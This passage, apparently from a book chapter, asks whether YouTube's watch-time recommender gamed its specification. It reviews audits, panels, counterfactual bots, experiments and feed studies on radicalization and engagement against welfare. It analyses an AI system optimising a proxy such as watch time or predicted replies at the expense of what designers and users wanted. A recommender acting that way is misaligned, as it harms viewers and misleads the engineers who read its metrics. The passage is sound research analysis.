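One reply is that YouTube wanted money, but extreme videos didn't bring it in because advertisers don't like to appear beside them. The Los Angeles Times report describes boycotts that began in March 2017, after which YouTube removed advertisements from videos it considered questionable. Some channels lost millions of dollars. YouTube earns nothing directly from a video without advertisements, however long people watch it, and this was true of some of the videos in dispute. The ranking formula that Google's engineers published in 2016 had no term for revenue or reputation.

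Suppose that recommending extreme videos adds 10 million hours of viewing in a year, and that each hour leads to 5 cents of advertising revenue, perhaps because people stay on for other videos. The gain is $500,000. Suppose also that a boycott would cost $50 million, and that the recommendations make one more likely. All these numbers are invented:

| Added chance of a boycott | Advertising gained | Expected cost of boycott | Expected effect on profit |
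|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $500,000 | $50,000 | +$450,000 |
| 1% | $500,000 | $500,000 | 0 |
| 10% | $500,000 | $5,000,000 | −$4,500,000 |

The recommender adds the same 10 million hours of watch time in every row. Those hours serve the company well in the first row but lose it money in the last. In the last row, then, the recommender may be gaming its specification even if the company only ever wanted profit. Someone who thinks YouTube is purely greedy can therefore still describe the case as a failed proxy, as long as they think the company cared about its long-run profits and the recommender damaged them.

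The reply is weaker for the years before the boycotts, when extreme videos may well have been profitable. Caleb Cain, the young man whose story The New York Times told, watched most heavily in 2016, before the boycotts began. YouTube responded by taking advertisements off questionable videos in 2017, but it didn't announce the demotion of borderline content until January 2019. A company that wanted to keep viewers away from such videos would have started with its recommendations. YouTube seems at first to have been more concerned with keeping advertisers away from them.

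### Whose intent counts

"The company" is shorthand for people who wanted different things. In a 2016 paper on the recommender, YouTube engineers wrote that they rarely learned whether viewers were satisfied, so they at least saw watch time as a substitute for something else. Harris wanted Google to respect people's attention. The executives wanted a billion hours of watch time a day. Shareholders presumably wanted the share price to go up, and most of them had probably never thought about how YouTube ranks videos.

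Shareholders' wishes are a poor test of whether a system gamed its specification, because shareholders didn't specify anything. By that test, any profitable product would count as working correctly, even if it appalled the people who made it. If every engineer's wishes counted instead, nearly every product would be a failure, because somebody in a company of YouTube's size will always have hoped for something better.

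The DeepMind definition refers to the designer's intent, which points to the people who chose the objective and could change it. At YouTube these were the executives and senior engineers such as Goodrow, who proposed watch time and was responsible for the goal. They wanted people to watch more, and expected this to make viewers happier and the company richer.

The position is therefore largely right about heavy viewing. The executives asked for more hours and were delighted to get them, and when a teenager watched for six hours a day, the recommender was doing what they had asked. Extreme videos are different because every hour counted equally toward the goal, and neither the book nor the published exhibits contain any sign that an executive preferred extreme videos to others.

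### Whether tolerating a side effect means intending it

YouTube's executives didn't intend to promote extremism, since they would surely have been just as happy to reach a billion hours without any extreme videos. Similarly, a dentist who drills a tooth knows that it will hurt but isn't trying to cause pain, and would be pleased if the drill worked painlessly.

But specification gaming depends on whether the designers wanted a different result, not on whether they intended the bad one, and what people tolerate is evidence of what they want. Suppose YouTube knew its recommender was promoting extreme videos and could have stopped it by giving up 0.1 percent of watch time. If it declined, it preferred the extra viewing, and the recommender did what it wanted. If it had no workable way to tell extreme videos from ordinary ones, it could have tolerated them for years while wanting something else,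 and the measure it gave the recommender would still have been flawed.

YouTube had some means of acting, since it was already keeping racy and violent videos out of its recommendations. Whether the recommender did what the company wanted therefore depends largely on what the executives knew, and when. Guillaume Chaslot says he raised the problem with colleagues before he left in 2013. If his warning reached the people in charge and they put growth first, they were in Bob's position. If it never reached them, or they had no reason to believe it, the recommender may have been promoting videos they would have wanted to stop.

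The trial exhibits don't help much here because the lawyers who chose them wanted evidence about addiction. On the public record, specification gaming is most plausible for the years up to 2016, when the executives may not have known what some viewers were watching. It is least plausible for the two years before the demotion, when YouTube had taken advertising off videos it thought questionable but had not yet cut back its recommendations of borderline ones.

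## Whether recommendations led viewers to more extreme videos

What YouTube's executives knew matters only if the recommender was leading people to extreme videos, and each rival position depends on how often it did. If watch time failed as a proxy, recommendations must have caused extreme viewing that wouldn't otherwise have happened. If viewers simply got what they chose, recommendations must have mostly followed viewers' existing tastes. Anyone who says the company put growth ahead of safety assumes there was a sizeable harm to ignore.

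To measure the effect directly, a researcher would need to know what YouTube recommended to each viewer, what they watched, what they would have watched under a different recommender, and what they believed before and after. No outside researcher has had all of this for the same people, so each study covers part of it.

### Following recommendations without a viewer

In an audit, software collects and follows YouTube's recommendations without a human viewer. Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, audited 349 channels in four groups. One consisted of large media outlets, for comparison. The others, from mildest to most extreme, were the Intellectual Dark Web (academics and podcast hosts who discuss subjects such as race and IQ), the Alt-Lite (activists who flirt with white supremacist ideas but deny holding them) and the openly white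 nationalist Alt-Right. Between May and July 2019 the researchers collected more than two million recommendations. They then simulated viewers who started at a channel in one group and followed five recommendations at random.

At the time, YouTube recommended channels as well as videos. Simulated viewers who started from the Alt-Lite and followed channel recommendations came across an Alt-Right channel about 4 percent of the time. When they followed video recommendations, the figure was about 0.05 percent. The video figure is probably too high, because the simulation ignored recommendations that led to channels outside the researchers' list, and these made up more than three-quarters of video recommendations. Tufekci had complained about recommended and autoplayed videos, which by mid-2019 almost never led from the milder groups to the Alt-Right.

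But the simulated viewers had no viewing history, so YouTube couldn't tailor its recommendations to them. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues see the same weakness in a 2019 audit by Ledwich and Zaitsev, which found evidence against radicalization. Haroon's team avoided it by giving each of 100,000 automated browsers a viewing history. Each browser watched 100 videos for 30 seconds each, all from one of five political positions ranging from very left to very right. The researchers scored a video's politics from −1 to +1, based on which politicians and pundits the people who shared it followed on Twitter. Each browser then followed 20 "up next" recommendations in a row.

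The videos became only slightly more extreme along the way. The average score of the very-right videos rose from 0.77 to 0.79, and that of the very-left videos went from −0.75 to −0.79. The share of recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had classed as problematic rose more noticeably, from 1.2 percent at the first step to 2.5 percent at the tenth. Each browser received about 80 recommendations, so even at this low rate, 36 percent of browsers encountered at least one problematic channel. The "problematic" label is broad, covering socialists, religious conservatives and the Intellectual Dark Web as well as QAnon and white nationalist channels.

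Papadamou (2021), in *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube*, simulated casual viewing and concluded that platforms may play an active role in steering people towards extreme videos linked to incels, an online community of "involuntary celibates" known for its misogyny. Haroon and colleagues cite an estimate from his research group that viewers who start from moderate videos have a 6.3 percent chance of encountering a problematic recommendation. But Papadamou also found that pseudoscience was more common in search results than on the home page or among up-next recommendations.

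All these audits show where people would end up if they took whatever YouTube offered. Real viewers ignore nearly all of it.

### Recording what people watched

In the panel study *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022), 1,181 American adults used a browser extension that logged the videos they opened and the recommendations beside them from July to December 2020. The researchers combined existing lists to identify 290 extremist channels, including Stefan Molyneux's, and 322 "alternative" ones, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. The alternative category includes popular entertainment, with Joe Rogan's podcast accounting for over a fifth of the time people spent on those channels.

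Only 6 percent of participants watched anything from an extremist channel, and 0.6 percent of all participants accounted for 80 percent of the time spent watching these channels. About 85 percent of views of extremist channels came from people who subscribed to at least one of them. Attitudes that participants had expressed in a 2018 survey strongly predicted how much extremist video they watched. The researchers' model predicts five seconds a week for someone with the lowest score for hostile sexism and 51 minutes for someone with the highest.

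Chen and colleagues also counted how often people went down a "rabbit hole", by applying four conditions in turn:

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| Came from a milder type of channel | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| Did not subscribe to the recommended channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
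| Did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

For extremist channels alone, 1 percent of participants met all four conditions. That is only about a dozen people, so the estimate is rough.

The last two conditions exclude a case that critics care about. Someone who discovered an extremist channel through a recommendation in 2017, subscribed, and was still watching in 2020 counts as already wanting the videos. Chen and colleagues accept that the most susceptible people may have been radicalized before 2019 and describe their count as a lower bound.

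*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used a much larger panel, with desktop browsing records from 309,813 Americans between January 2016 and December 2019, but the records didn't include YouTube's recommendations. The researchers sorted 974 political channels into six categories based on earlier researchers' labels. Their far-right category included the channels labelled Alt-Right.

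They reasoned that if recommendations were driving people to far-right videos, most views of those videos should follow directly from another YouTube video. But 36 percent did, compared with 40 percent for mainstream left-wing videos. Another 41 percent of far-right views came from other websites. Far-right videos should also have been more common late in a session and in longer sessions, but they weren't. People who mainly watched far-right videos were about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right websites, which suggests that many of them would have found such material without YouTube.

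The researchers treat the home page as an alternative to recommendations, although the recommender chooses much of what appears there. Adding the 8 percent of far-right views that began on the home page raises the share that recommendations could have directly caused to about 44 percent. The true share could be lower, since people can also reach a video through a link in another video's description. It could also be higher, because the records can show the wrong source for a view when someone has several tabs open.

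The session test wouldn't detect slow change. Four-fifths of sessions had only one video, and Caleb Cain's conversion took about two years. Someone who watched one slightly more extreme video every evening would show no escalation within any session.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared people's viewing from one month to the next. They looked at "anti-woke" channels, which oppose progressive movements on race and gender and which critics describe as a gateway to the far right. About 2 percent of people who mainly watched these channels had switched to mainly watching far-right channels a month later, while 6 percent of far-right viewers had switched to anti-woke channels. But more than twice as many people watched anti-woke videos as far-right videos in a typical month, so the numbers of people switching in each direction may have been closer than the percentages.

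### A path that few people take

The audits seem more alarming than the panels. More than a third of the browsers in Haroon's audit encountered a problematic channel, while only 3 percent of the participants in Chen's panel followed a recommendation down a rabbit hole. The two studies used different lists of channels, but their results differ mainly because an audit tests whether recommendations can lead to such channels, while a panel measures how many people follow them there.

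Suppose that YouTube shows two people 1,000 recommendations each in a month, 20 of them for extreme videos. One finds such videos off-putting and clicks on one in a thousand, so he watches one about every four years. The other is curious and clicks on one in ten, so he watches two a month. An auditor would report the same 20 recommendations for both. A panel researcher would find that nearly all the extreme viewing came from the curious man, and might conclude that his taste explained it. Both measurements would be correct, but neither would show how many extreme videos the curious man would have watched without those recommendations.

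In practice, the two men's recommendations would diverge. When participants in Chen and colleagues' study watched a video from an extremist channel, 41 percent of the recommendations beside it were for extremist channels. Such recommendations were very rare beside mainstream news or non-political videos. A small difference in initial curiosity can therefore lead to a large difference in what YouTube recommends, which makes it hard to tell how much of the later viewing is due to taste.

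### Counterfactual bots

To separate taste from recommendations, one would like to compare a viewer with an identical person who watches by a different rule. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, approximated this with bots, programs that copy real viewers. The experiment works like this:

1. The researchers take a sequence of 120 videos that a real person watched. Their sequences came from a panel of Americans whose desktop browsing was recorded from October 2021 to December 2022.
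2. They log four bots into separate YouTube accounts with no viewing history, and all four watch the person's first 60 videos. YouTube now has the same information about each bot's tastes.
3. One bot, the control, watches the person's other 60 videos.
4. The other three bots choose 60 videos by rule. One always takes the top recommendation in the sidebar, one picks at random from the sidebar's top 30, and one picks at random from the home page's top 15.
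5. The researchers score each video's partisanship and compare the control with each of the other bots.

They call the result the viewer's preference:

$$\hat y_{\text{preference}} = y_{\text{control}} - y_{\text{rule}}$$

Here $y_{\text{control}}$ is the partisanship of what the person watched, and $y_{\text{rule}}$ is the partisanship of what a bot got by relying on recommendations. Right-wing videos have positive scores. For a right-wing viewer, a positive difference means the person's own choices were more partisan than the recommendations, while a negative difference would mean the recommender was leading towards more extreme videos.

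The team ran the bots in early 2023 on 125 sequences, 93 of them from people who had watched a lot of far-right video. The scores, which earlier researchers had derived partly from Reddit data, average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.08. Scores more than two standard deviations to the right of the average counted as far right.

On average, real viewers chose videos further right than the bots did under all three rules. In the team's statistical model, the difference started at 0.029 for the top sidebar recommendation, 0.016 for a random one and 0.047 for the home page. For the top sidebar recommendation, it grew by about 0.003 with each far-right video among the first 60. Ignoring the model's smaller terms, a person with 30 such videos would go on to choose videos about 0.12 further right than YouTube's top recommendations, or one and a half standard deviations. For people who watched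 centrist news, the bots and the real viewers differed little.

The bots also help explain a result from the earlier panel. People who watched a burst of four far-right videos in one session later watched about 30 seconds more far-right video a day than similar people who hadn't. After bursts like these, bots that relied on recommendations mostly got milder videos than the real viewers chose, so the bursts probably reflected a change in the viewers' own interests rather than setting off an overreaction by the recommender.

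In another test, bots watched 30 far-right videos and then copied the viewing habits of someone with centrist tastes. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, although a few were still on the home page after 90. At least in 2023, then, people who lost interest in far-right videos could mostly stop YouTube from recommending them by watching something else.

This is the best causal evidence available, but it doesn't measure what people would have watched without the recommender. The control bot copies someone who was using YouTube with recommendations on the page. Suppose the home page offers 14 videos with a score of 0 and one far-right video with a score of 0.30, and a viewer always picks the far-right one. A bot that picks at random will average 0.02. The method would correctly show that the viewer picks more extreme videos than the average recommendation, but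 he may have found the far-right video only because YouTube recommended it.

The bots also have no opinions to change. If years of recommendations had created a viewer's taste for the far right, the experiment would count it as his own preference. In *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) raise a related problem with controlled studies of recommenders: nobody in the control group is isolated from the recommender's indirect effects. On YouTube, for example, all four bots choose among videos whose creators may have adapted to what the recommender promotes.

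### From watching to believing

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments from 2021 and 2022 on whether recommendations change opinions. The researchers built a site that looks like YouTube and controlled its recommendations. Participants saw a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each from four options. Some participants got a balanced choice, with two videos on the same side as the last one and two on the other. The rest got a slanted choice, with three on the same side and one on the other. The researchers measured opinions about a week beforehand and right afterwards, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

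The slanted options changed what people watched. Among conservatives, for example, the share of liberal videos watched was 12 percentage points lower than with balanced options. But opinions barely moved, except in one of the minimum-wage experiments, where slanted options shifted conservatives to the right by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05.

In 2024, a fourth experiment assigned people videos instead of letting them choose. The videos either grew steadily more extreme or stayed at the same level. Across all four experiments, with 8,883 people, the researchers found no substantial effect on political attitudes.

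Participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the site, whereas Cain watched thousands of videos. Liu and colleagues reply that comparable persuasion experiments typically last under two minutes and often find strong effects. That is a fair answer to the claim that a single evening on YouTube turns ordinary people into extremists, but it doesn't address the possibility that the change takes a year. The topics were also less extreme than those in the accusation, because the researchers thought it unethical to show people white nationalist videos.

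The experiments also couldn't have detected a large effect on a few people. The smallest average shift they could reliably detect was 0.02 to 0.04. If 1 percent of participants had moved halfway along the scale and nobody else had moved, the average shift would have been only 0.005.

Chandio and Nithyanand surveyed people twice, a year apart, which leaves time for slower change. They asked each person about two issues and used whichever showed the larger rise in support for lawbreaking or violence. Anyone whose support rose by more than about 1.45 points on a seven-point scale counted as having become more extreme. About 14 percent of participants met this test, including the 52 people whose viewing the researchers studied. Taking the larger of two changes exaggerates the movement, because random fluctuation in people's answers would look like a rise on average, so some of the 52 may not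 have become more extreme.

The channels this group watched unusually heavily were mostly news channels, and included CNN, MSNBC, Fox and Ben Shapiro's show. Few people would describe watching these channels as going down a rabbit hole. The researchers also had no record of what YouTube recommended, so they couldn't tell whether recommendations had brought anyone to these channels.

### The years before 2019

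Most of this evidence comes from outside the period the accusation covers, roughly 2012 to 2019. YouTube began demoting borderline videos in January 2019. If that worked, a 2023 study would probably find that the recommender steered viewers toward less extreme videos, even if the 2016 recommender had steered them toward more extreme ones. Hosseinmardi and colleagues say in their bot study that testing this would require recreating the old YouTube, which as far as they know is impossible.

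*A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020) covers recommendations collected from October 2018, three months before the demotion, to February 2020. Every day, the researchers took the latest video from each of about 1,100 popular news and information channels and collected the top 20 recommendations. They then analysed the day's 1,000 most recommended videos with software that used the text of a video and its comments to classify whether it promoted a conspiracy theory. Of the videos the software flagged, 78 percent were conspiracy videos, and it caught 86 percent of all the conspiracy videos. The researchers adjusted their estimates for the false alarms.

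At the peak in late 2018, almost 10 percent of these recommendations were for conspiracy videos. The share fell to about 3 percent by June 2019 and then rose again. If recommendations beside popular videos are given more weight, the share was only about 40 percent lower at the end of the study than when YouTube announced the demotion.

These recommendations appeared beside videos from popular information channels, and YouTube had no viewing history to base them on, so they are good evidence that it was offering conspiracy videos to people who hadn't asked for them. But late 2018 was a peak and may not be typical of earlier years. The most common topics were alternative science and history, such as aliens and the pyramids, followed by religious prophecy and then political conspiracies such as QAnon. The researchers also didn't record whether anyone clicked.

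For earlier years, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used 72 million comments to track who had moved between channels. Of the people who commented only on Alt-Lite or Intellectual Dark Web channels in 2017 and could still be tracked in 2018, about 12 percent commented on Alt-Right videos in 2018, compared with about 5 percent of those who had commented only on large media channels. The researchers could also identify about 40 percent of the Alt-Right's commenters in 2018 as people who had once commented only on the milder channels.

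This shows that a substantial number of people began to engage with more extreme channels before the demotion, but not that recommendations led them there or that their views had changed. Commenters are also unusual among viewers, because they care enough about a video to write about it.

The panel of Hosseinmardi and colleagues includes three full years before the demotion. Over the whole period, about 0.05 percent of YouTube users in the panel watched mainly far-right political videos in a given month. That share peaked at the end of 2016 and then declined slightly, but the far right's share of all viewing time rose from 0.17 percent in 2016 to 0.30 percent in 2019. Something may have been drawing a small group further in, or casual viewers may have left while enthusiasts stayed. The researchers' session test is evidence against the recommender being the cause, but it combines all four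 years and can't detect gradual change.

| Study | Period of the data | Recommendations | Real people's viewing | Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, comments | 2006–2018 | No | Comments only | No |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, panel | 2016–2019 | No | Yes | No |
| Faddoul and colleagues | October 2018–February 2020 | Yes | No | No |
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, audit | May–July 2019 | Yes | No | No |
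| Chen and colleagues | July–December 2020 | Yes | Yes | Earlier survey |
| Chandio and Nithyanand | 2021–2022 | No | Yes | Before and after |
| Liu and colleagues | 2021–2024 | Set by researchers | On a copy of YouTube | Before and after |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, bots | 2021–2023 | Yes | Copied by bots | No |

None of these studies recorded what YouTube recommended before October 2018, and none measured changes in viewers' opinions before 2021. Liu and colleagues partly address this by making their recommendations more slanted than YouTube's own. Their results suggest that even a much more one-sided recommender wouldn't have changed most people's opinions on ordinary policy questions in half an hour. But the old recommender could still have influenced some people over several years.

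### Exposure, viewing, belief and action

People use "radicalization" to mean four different things, and the evidence differs for each. Pappalardo and colleagues found that researchers use the word both for recommended items that become more extreme and for people who do, so two studies can reach opposite conclusions about whether YouTube radicalizes people and both be correct.

The charge that YouTube radicalized viewers is partly true if radicalization means being recommended extreme content. In late 2018, YouTube recommended conspiracy videos alongside videos from ordinary information channels. In 2020 it was still recommending extremist channels to people who watched them, though by then it rarely recommended them to anyone else. The evidence that it recommended politically extreme videos before late 2018 is mostly anecdotes and Chaslot's own tracking.

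Recommendations also led some people to watch extreme videos. In 2020, this was rare among people who didn't already subscribe to similar channels. Between 2016 and 2019, recommendations may have led directly to as many as two-fifths of views of far-right videos, but nobody knows how many of those views would have happened anyway.

The experiments make it unlikely that recommendations have a large, rapid effect on the average viewer's beliefs. They don't rule out a slow effect, or one limited to susceptible people such as Cain. None of the studies measured whether recommendations led anyone to commit violence or join an extremist movement.

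### How large the effect would have to be

YouTube radicalization is a case of specification gaming only if ranking by watch time led to more extreme viewing than ranking by another objective would have. None of these researchers could test this, because they could not change YouTube's ranking objective.

If recommendations were shown to lead viewers to more extreme videos, even a small average effect could count as specification gaming, because DeepMind's broad definition sets no minimum size. YouTube has more than 250 million users in the United States. In Chen and colleagues' study, 1 percent of participants followed a recommendation to an unfamiliar kind of extremist channel. If all US users behaved the same way, that would be about 2.5 million people in roughly five months. Most of them might watch one video and forget it, so the number matters only if YouTube's designers wanted to prevent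 even a single viewing.

A large effect on a few people could also be enough, but here the definitions can give different results. Laidlaw and colleagues compare the total amount of what the designers want before and after optimisation. Suppose that switching from clicks to watch time benefits each of a million viewers by one unit, and that radicalizing a person does 10,000 units of harm. If the switch radicalizes 50 people, the total still rises by half a million units, so by Laidlaw's definition no reward hacking has occurred. If it radicalizes 200, the total falls by a million and the case may qualify. Under the DeepMind definition, radicalizing 50 people could also count if the designers had intended that nobody be radicalized.

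None of the existing studies could tell these possibilities apart. In a panel of 310,000 people, 50 cases per million would be about 15 people, and 200 per million would be about 62. To find them, the researchers would need to know what everyone in the panel believed and work out which of those who became extremists would have done so without YouTube.

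## Whether watching shows what people want

A recommender that leads people to extreme videos may still be serving them, if their watch time reflects what they want. Watch time was a bad proxy for what viewers wanted only if they watched videos they would rather not have watched. Revealed-preference theory can't settle whether they did, because it describes people's choices but not whether those choices are good for them.

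### A viewer with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who has absent-mindedly eaten most of a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping somebody will take it away. The researchers built a mathematical model of an online platform in the host's position. The people who run it care only about making their users happy, not about advertising, but they can observe only what users do.

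In the model, a user looks at one item after another, and two selves share control. The reflective self looks ahead and decides whether to visit the site at all. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. Kleinberg and colleagues count the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. Four quantities determine what happens:

- $\bar v$ is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self is still interested.
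- $W$ is the value of whatever else the person could do in the time one item takes.
- $q$ is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- $p$ is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the person goes straight on to the next one. The researchers call this "moreishness".

A session has two parts. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, which takes $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and each of these brings a net benefit of $\bar v - W$. After that the reflective self wants to leave, but it can't do so until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This takes a further $p/(1-p)$ items on average, each of which costs the person $W$. The expected number of items, $E[T]$, and the expected net benefit, $E[S]$, are therefore

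$$E[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}\qquad\qquad E[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self stays away and both quantities are zero. The table gives some invented cases, all with $W=1$.

| Videos on offer | $p$ | $q$ | $\bar v$ | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2 | 14 | 6 |
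| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.929 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Long-winded | 0 | 0.95 | 1.3 | 20 | 6 |

In both the second and third rows, the platform's engineers would see viewing rise from 10 videos to 14. The viewer is worse off by 4 in one case and better off by 4 in the other, and the engineers couldn't tell which from the length of the session. If they kept making the videos more moreish, viewing would peak at 20 videos when $p$ reached about 0.91, by which point a visit would be worth nothing to the viewer. If $p$ rose slightly further, the viewer would quit the site.

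The long-winded videos do harm in a different way. They take so long to satisfy the viewer that he watches twice as many as at the start and gets less out of them, even though his impulsive self plays no part and he never stays longer than he means to. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that whenever the content that maximises viewing is worse for the viewer than the best content available, it must be either more moreish, or both slower to satisfy and less valuable per item. Their example of the second kind is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. This is very close to the bow tie case, in which Cristos Goodrow preferred the ten-minute video to the one-minute one.

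In this model, viewing and benefit can rise together for a while if moreish videos are also more valuable. If no video is very moreish and all are about equally valuable, maximising viewing gives people nearly the best result available. The model therefore shows that watch time can mislead well-meaning engineers, but not that it misled YouTube's, and nobody has measured $p$ for conspiracy videos.

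In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) simulated a recommender that picks one video a day for each of 150 imaginary users. Users were more likely to finish videos that suited their preferences or exploited their weaknesses, such as a love of cliffhangers, but only the match with their preferences benefited them. When the system knew everything about a user and maximised the chance of a complete viewing, users finished about 77 percent of the videos but were worse off than if they had done something else, with an average score of −2.4. When it chose the video each user would like best, they finished only 46 percent, but the average score was about +3.

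The researchers decided how much the users' other activities were worth, so the negative sign of the result doesn't mean much. The gap between the two systems follows from the assumption that some of what draws viewers to a video is worth nothing to them. Gorman and Armstrong also explain that behaviour can't confirm this assumption, because the same choices are consistent with many combinations of what people want and how poorly they pursue it. Somebody therefore has to decide which choices to count as mistakes.

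### What people choose and what they would ideally choose

For *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked 898 people how much they would "ACTUALLY" and how much they would "IDEALLY" want to read each of 52 news articles. They trained one recommender on each set of answers. They then gave each of 6,488 new participants one recommendation, either from one of the two recommenders or at random. Participants chose between the recommended article and a random one, but whatever they chose, they all read and rated the recommended article.

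The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two recommenders would have picked different articles:

| | "Actual" recommender | "Ideal" recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |

If the aim was for people to feel they had spent their time well, an engineer who saw only the first row would have kept the wrong recommender. But people enjoyed the articles from the "actual" recommender more, and enjoyment has some value, so those clicks weren't simply errors. The experiment also covered only one news article per person, which is very different from years of watching YouTube.

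### Two studies of X

The best evidence from a working platform comes from Twitter, now X. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared two sets of tweets collected for each of 806 American users in February 2023. One set was the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown them, and the other was the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

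Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with its ranking than with a chronological feed. If time spent shows what people want, they should clearly have preferred the ranked tweets, but overall they preferred them by only 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, they rated the ranked ones lower than the chronological ones, by a modest 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets that the ranking picked were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations.

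*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared feeds with people's values instead of their opinions of particular posts. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds. They also rated how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others. Software scored the values each post expressed, and the researchers worked out which values X's "For You" ranking favoured among posts from accounts each user followed.

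They then checked whether the values a person cared about most were also the ones that appeared most. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orders matched exactly, and −1 that they were opposites. For the accounts people had chosen to follow, the average was 0.30. For the values the ranking promoted, it was −0.15, so the ranking tended slightly to promote values people cared about less. This second average was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. When the team repeated the study, it was similar for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans.

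The posts that people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but the posts they replied to hardly did, at 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people replied to posts that offended them, and that X then showed them more of them. In Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the senior researcher, Michael Bernstein, complains that platforms treat both agreement and anger as "a kind of desire for more of that kind of content".

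The researchers say this explanation still needs testing. Their data on individual behaviour covers 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and replies made up only 6.8 percent of engagement, so the data probably includes about 65 replies. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) provides better support. It quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who said that predicting replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", and that X cut ragebait by an order of magnitude when it gave far more weight to replies to friends. He gave no data, but if he is right, the fault lay in how X weighted one kind of behaviour, and X could largely fix it without asking anyone about their values.

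### How far this applies to YouTube

That explanation doesn't apply well to YouTube. Someone who hates a post can reply in ten seconds and move on. The YouTube ranker of 2016 predicted watch time, so an angry viewer would have had to keep watching a video he detested. Some people do, but that takes much more time than a reply.

But watching takes less thought than liking or reposting. Milli and colleagues cite researchers who argue that passive behaviour, such as lingering on a post or letting a video run, reflects automatic biases more than deliberate choice. If they are right, watch time should be a worse guide to people's values than likes, and autoplay would make it even worse.

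The two X studies also concern ordinary users, not the small minority who watch nearly all the extreme video on YouTube. There is evidence that this minority's viewing matches their attitudes, since the attitudes that Chen and colleagues' participants had expressed in an earlier survey predicted how much extreme video they watched. Someone who scores high for hostile sexism and then watches extremist channels is acting consistently with his survey answers, though he might still wish that he watched less. The X results are therefore a good reason to doubt that engagement always shows what people want, but they don't show how large the gap was between what the viewers in the radicalization story watched and what they wanted.

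### Regretted videos

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gave volunteers a browser extension for flagging YouTube videos they regretted watching. According to its *YouTube Regrets Report*, 37,380 volunteers offered data, and they flagged 3,362 videos between July 2020 and May 2021. Mozilla reports that YouTube had recommended 71 percent of these videos, and that viewers were 40 percent more likely to regret a recommended video than one they had searched for.

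The 71 percent sounds worse than it is. YouTube says recommendations lead to more viewing than either subscriptions or searches do, so they would account for a large share of regretted videos even if people regretted every kind equally often. The 40 percent is more informative because it compares rates of regret. But people who search for a video already have some idea of what they want, so they would probably regret fewer videos under almost any recommender.

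The sample is also far from typical. People who install an extension to report bad recommendations presumably expect to find some, and only 1,662 of them, or about 4 percent, reported anything. Some may have been objecting to a video on other people's behalf. In Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets*, researchers checked the reports against YouTube's rules. Misinformation, especially about COVID-19, was the most common problem among the videos they thought YouTube should not host or should not recommend. Someone who flags a video as misinformation has usually not been persuaded by it. The project shows that YouTube recommended videos some viewers regretted seeing, but it was bound to miss the people whom those videos persuaded.

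### Time that people would rather not spend

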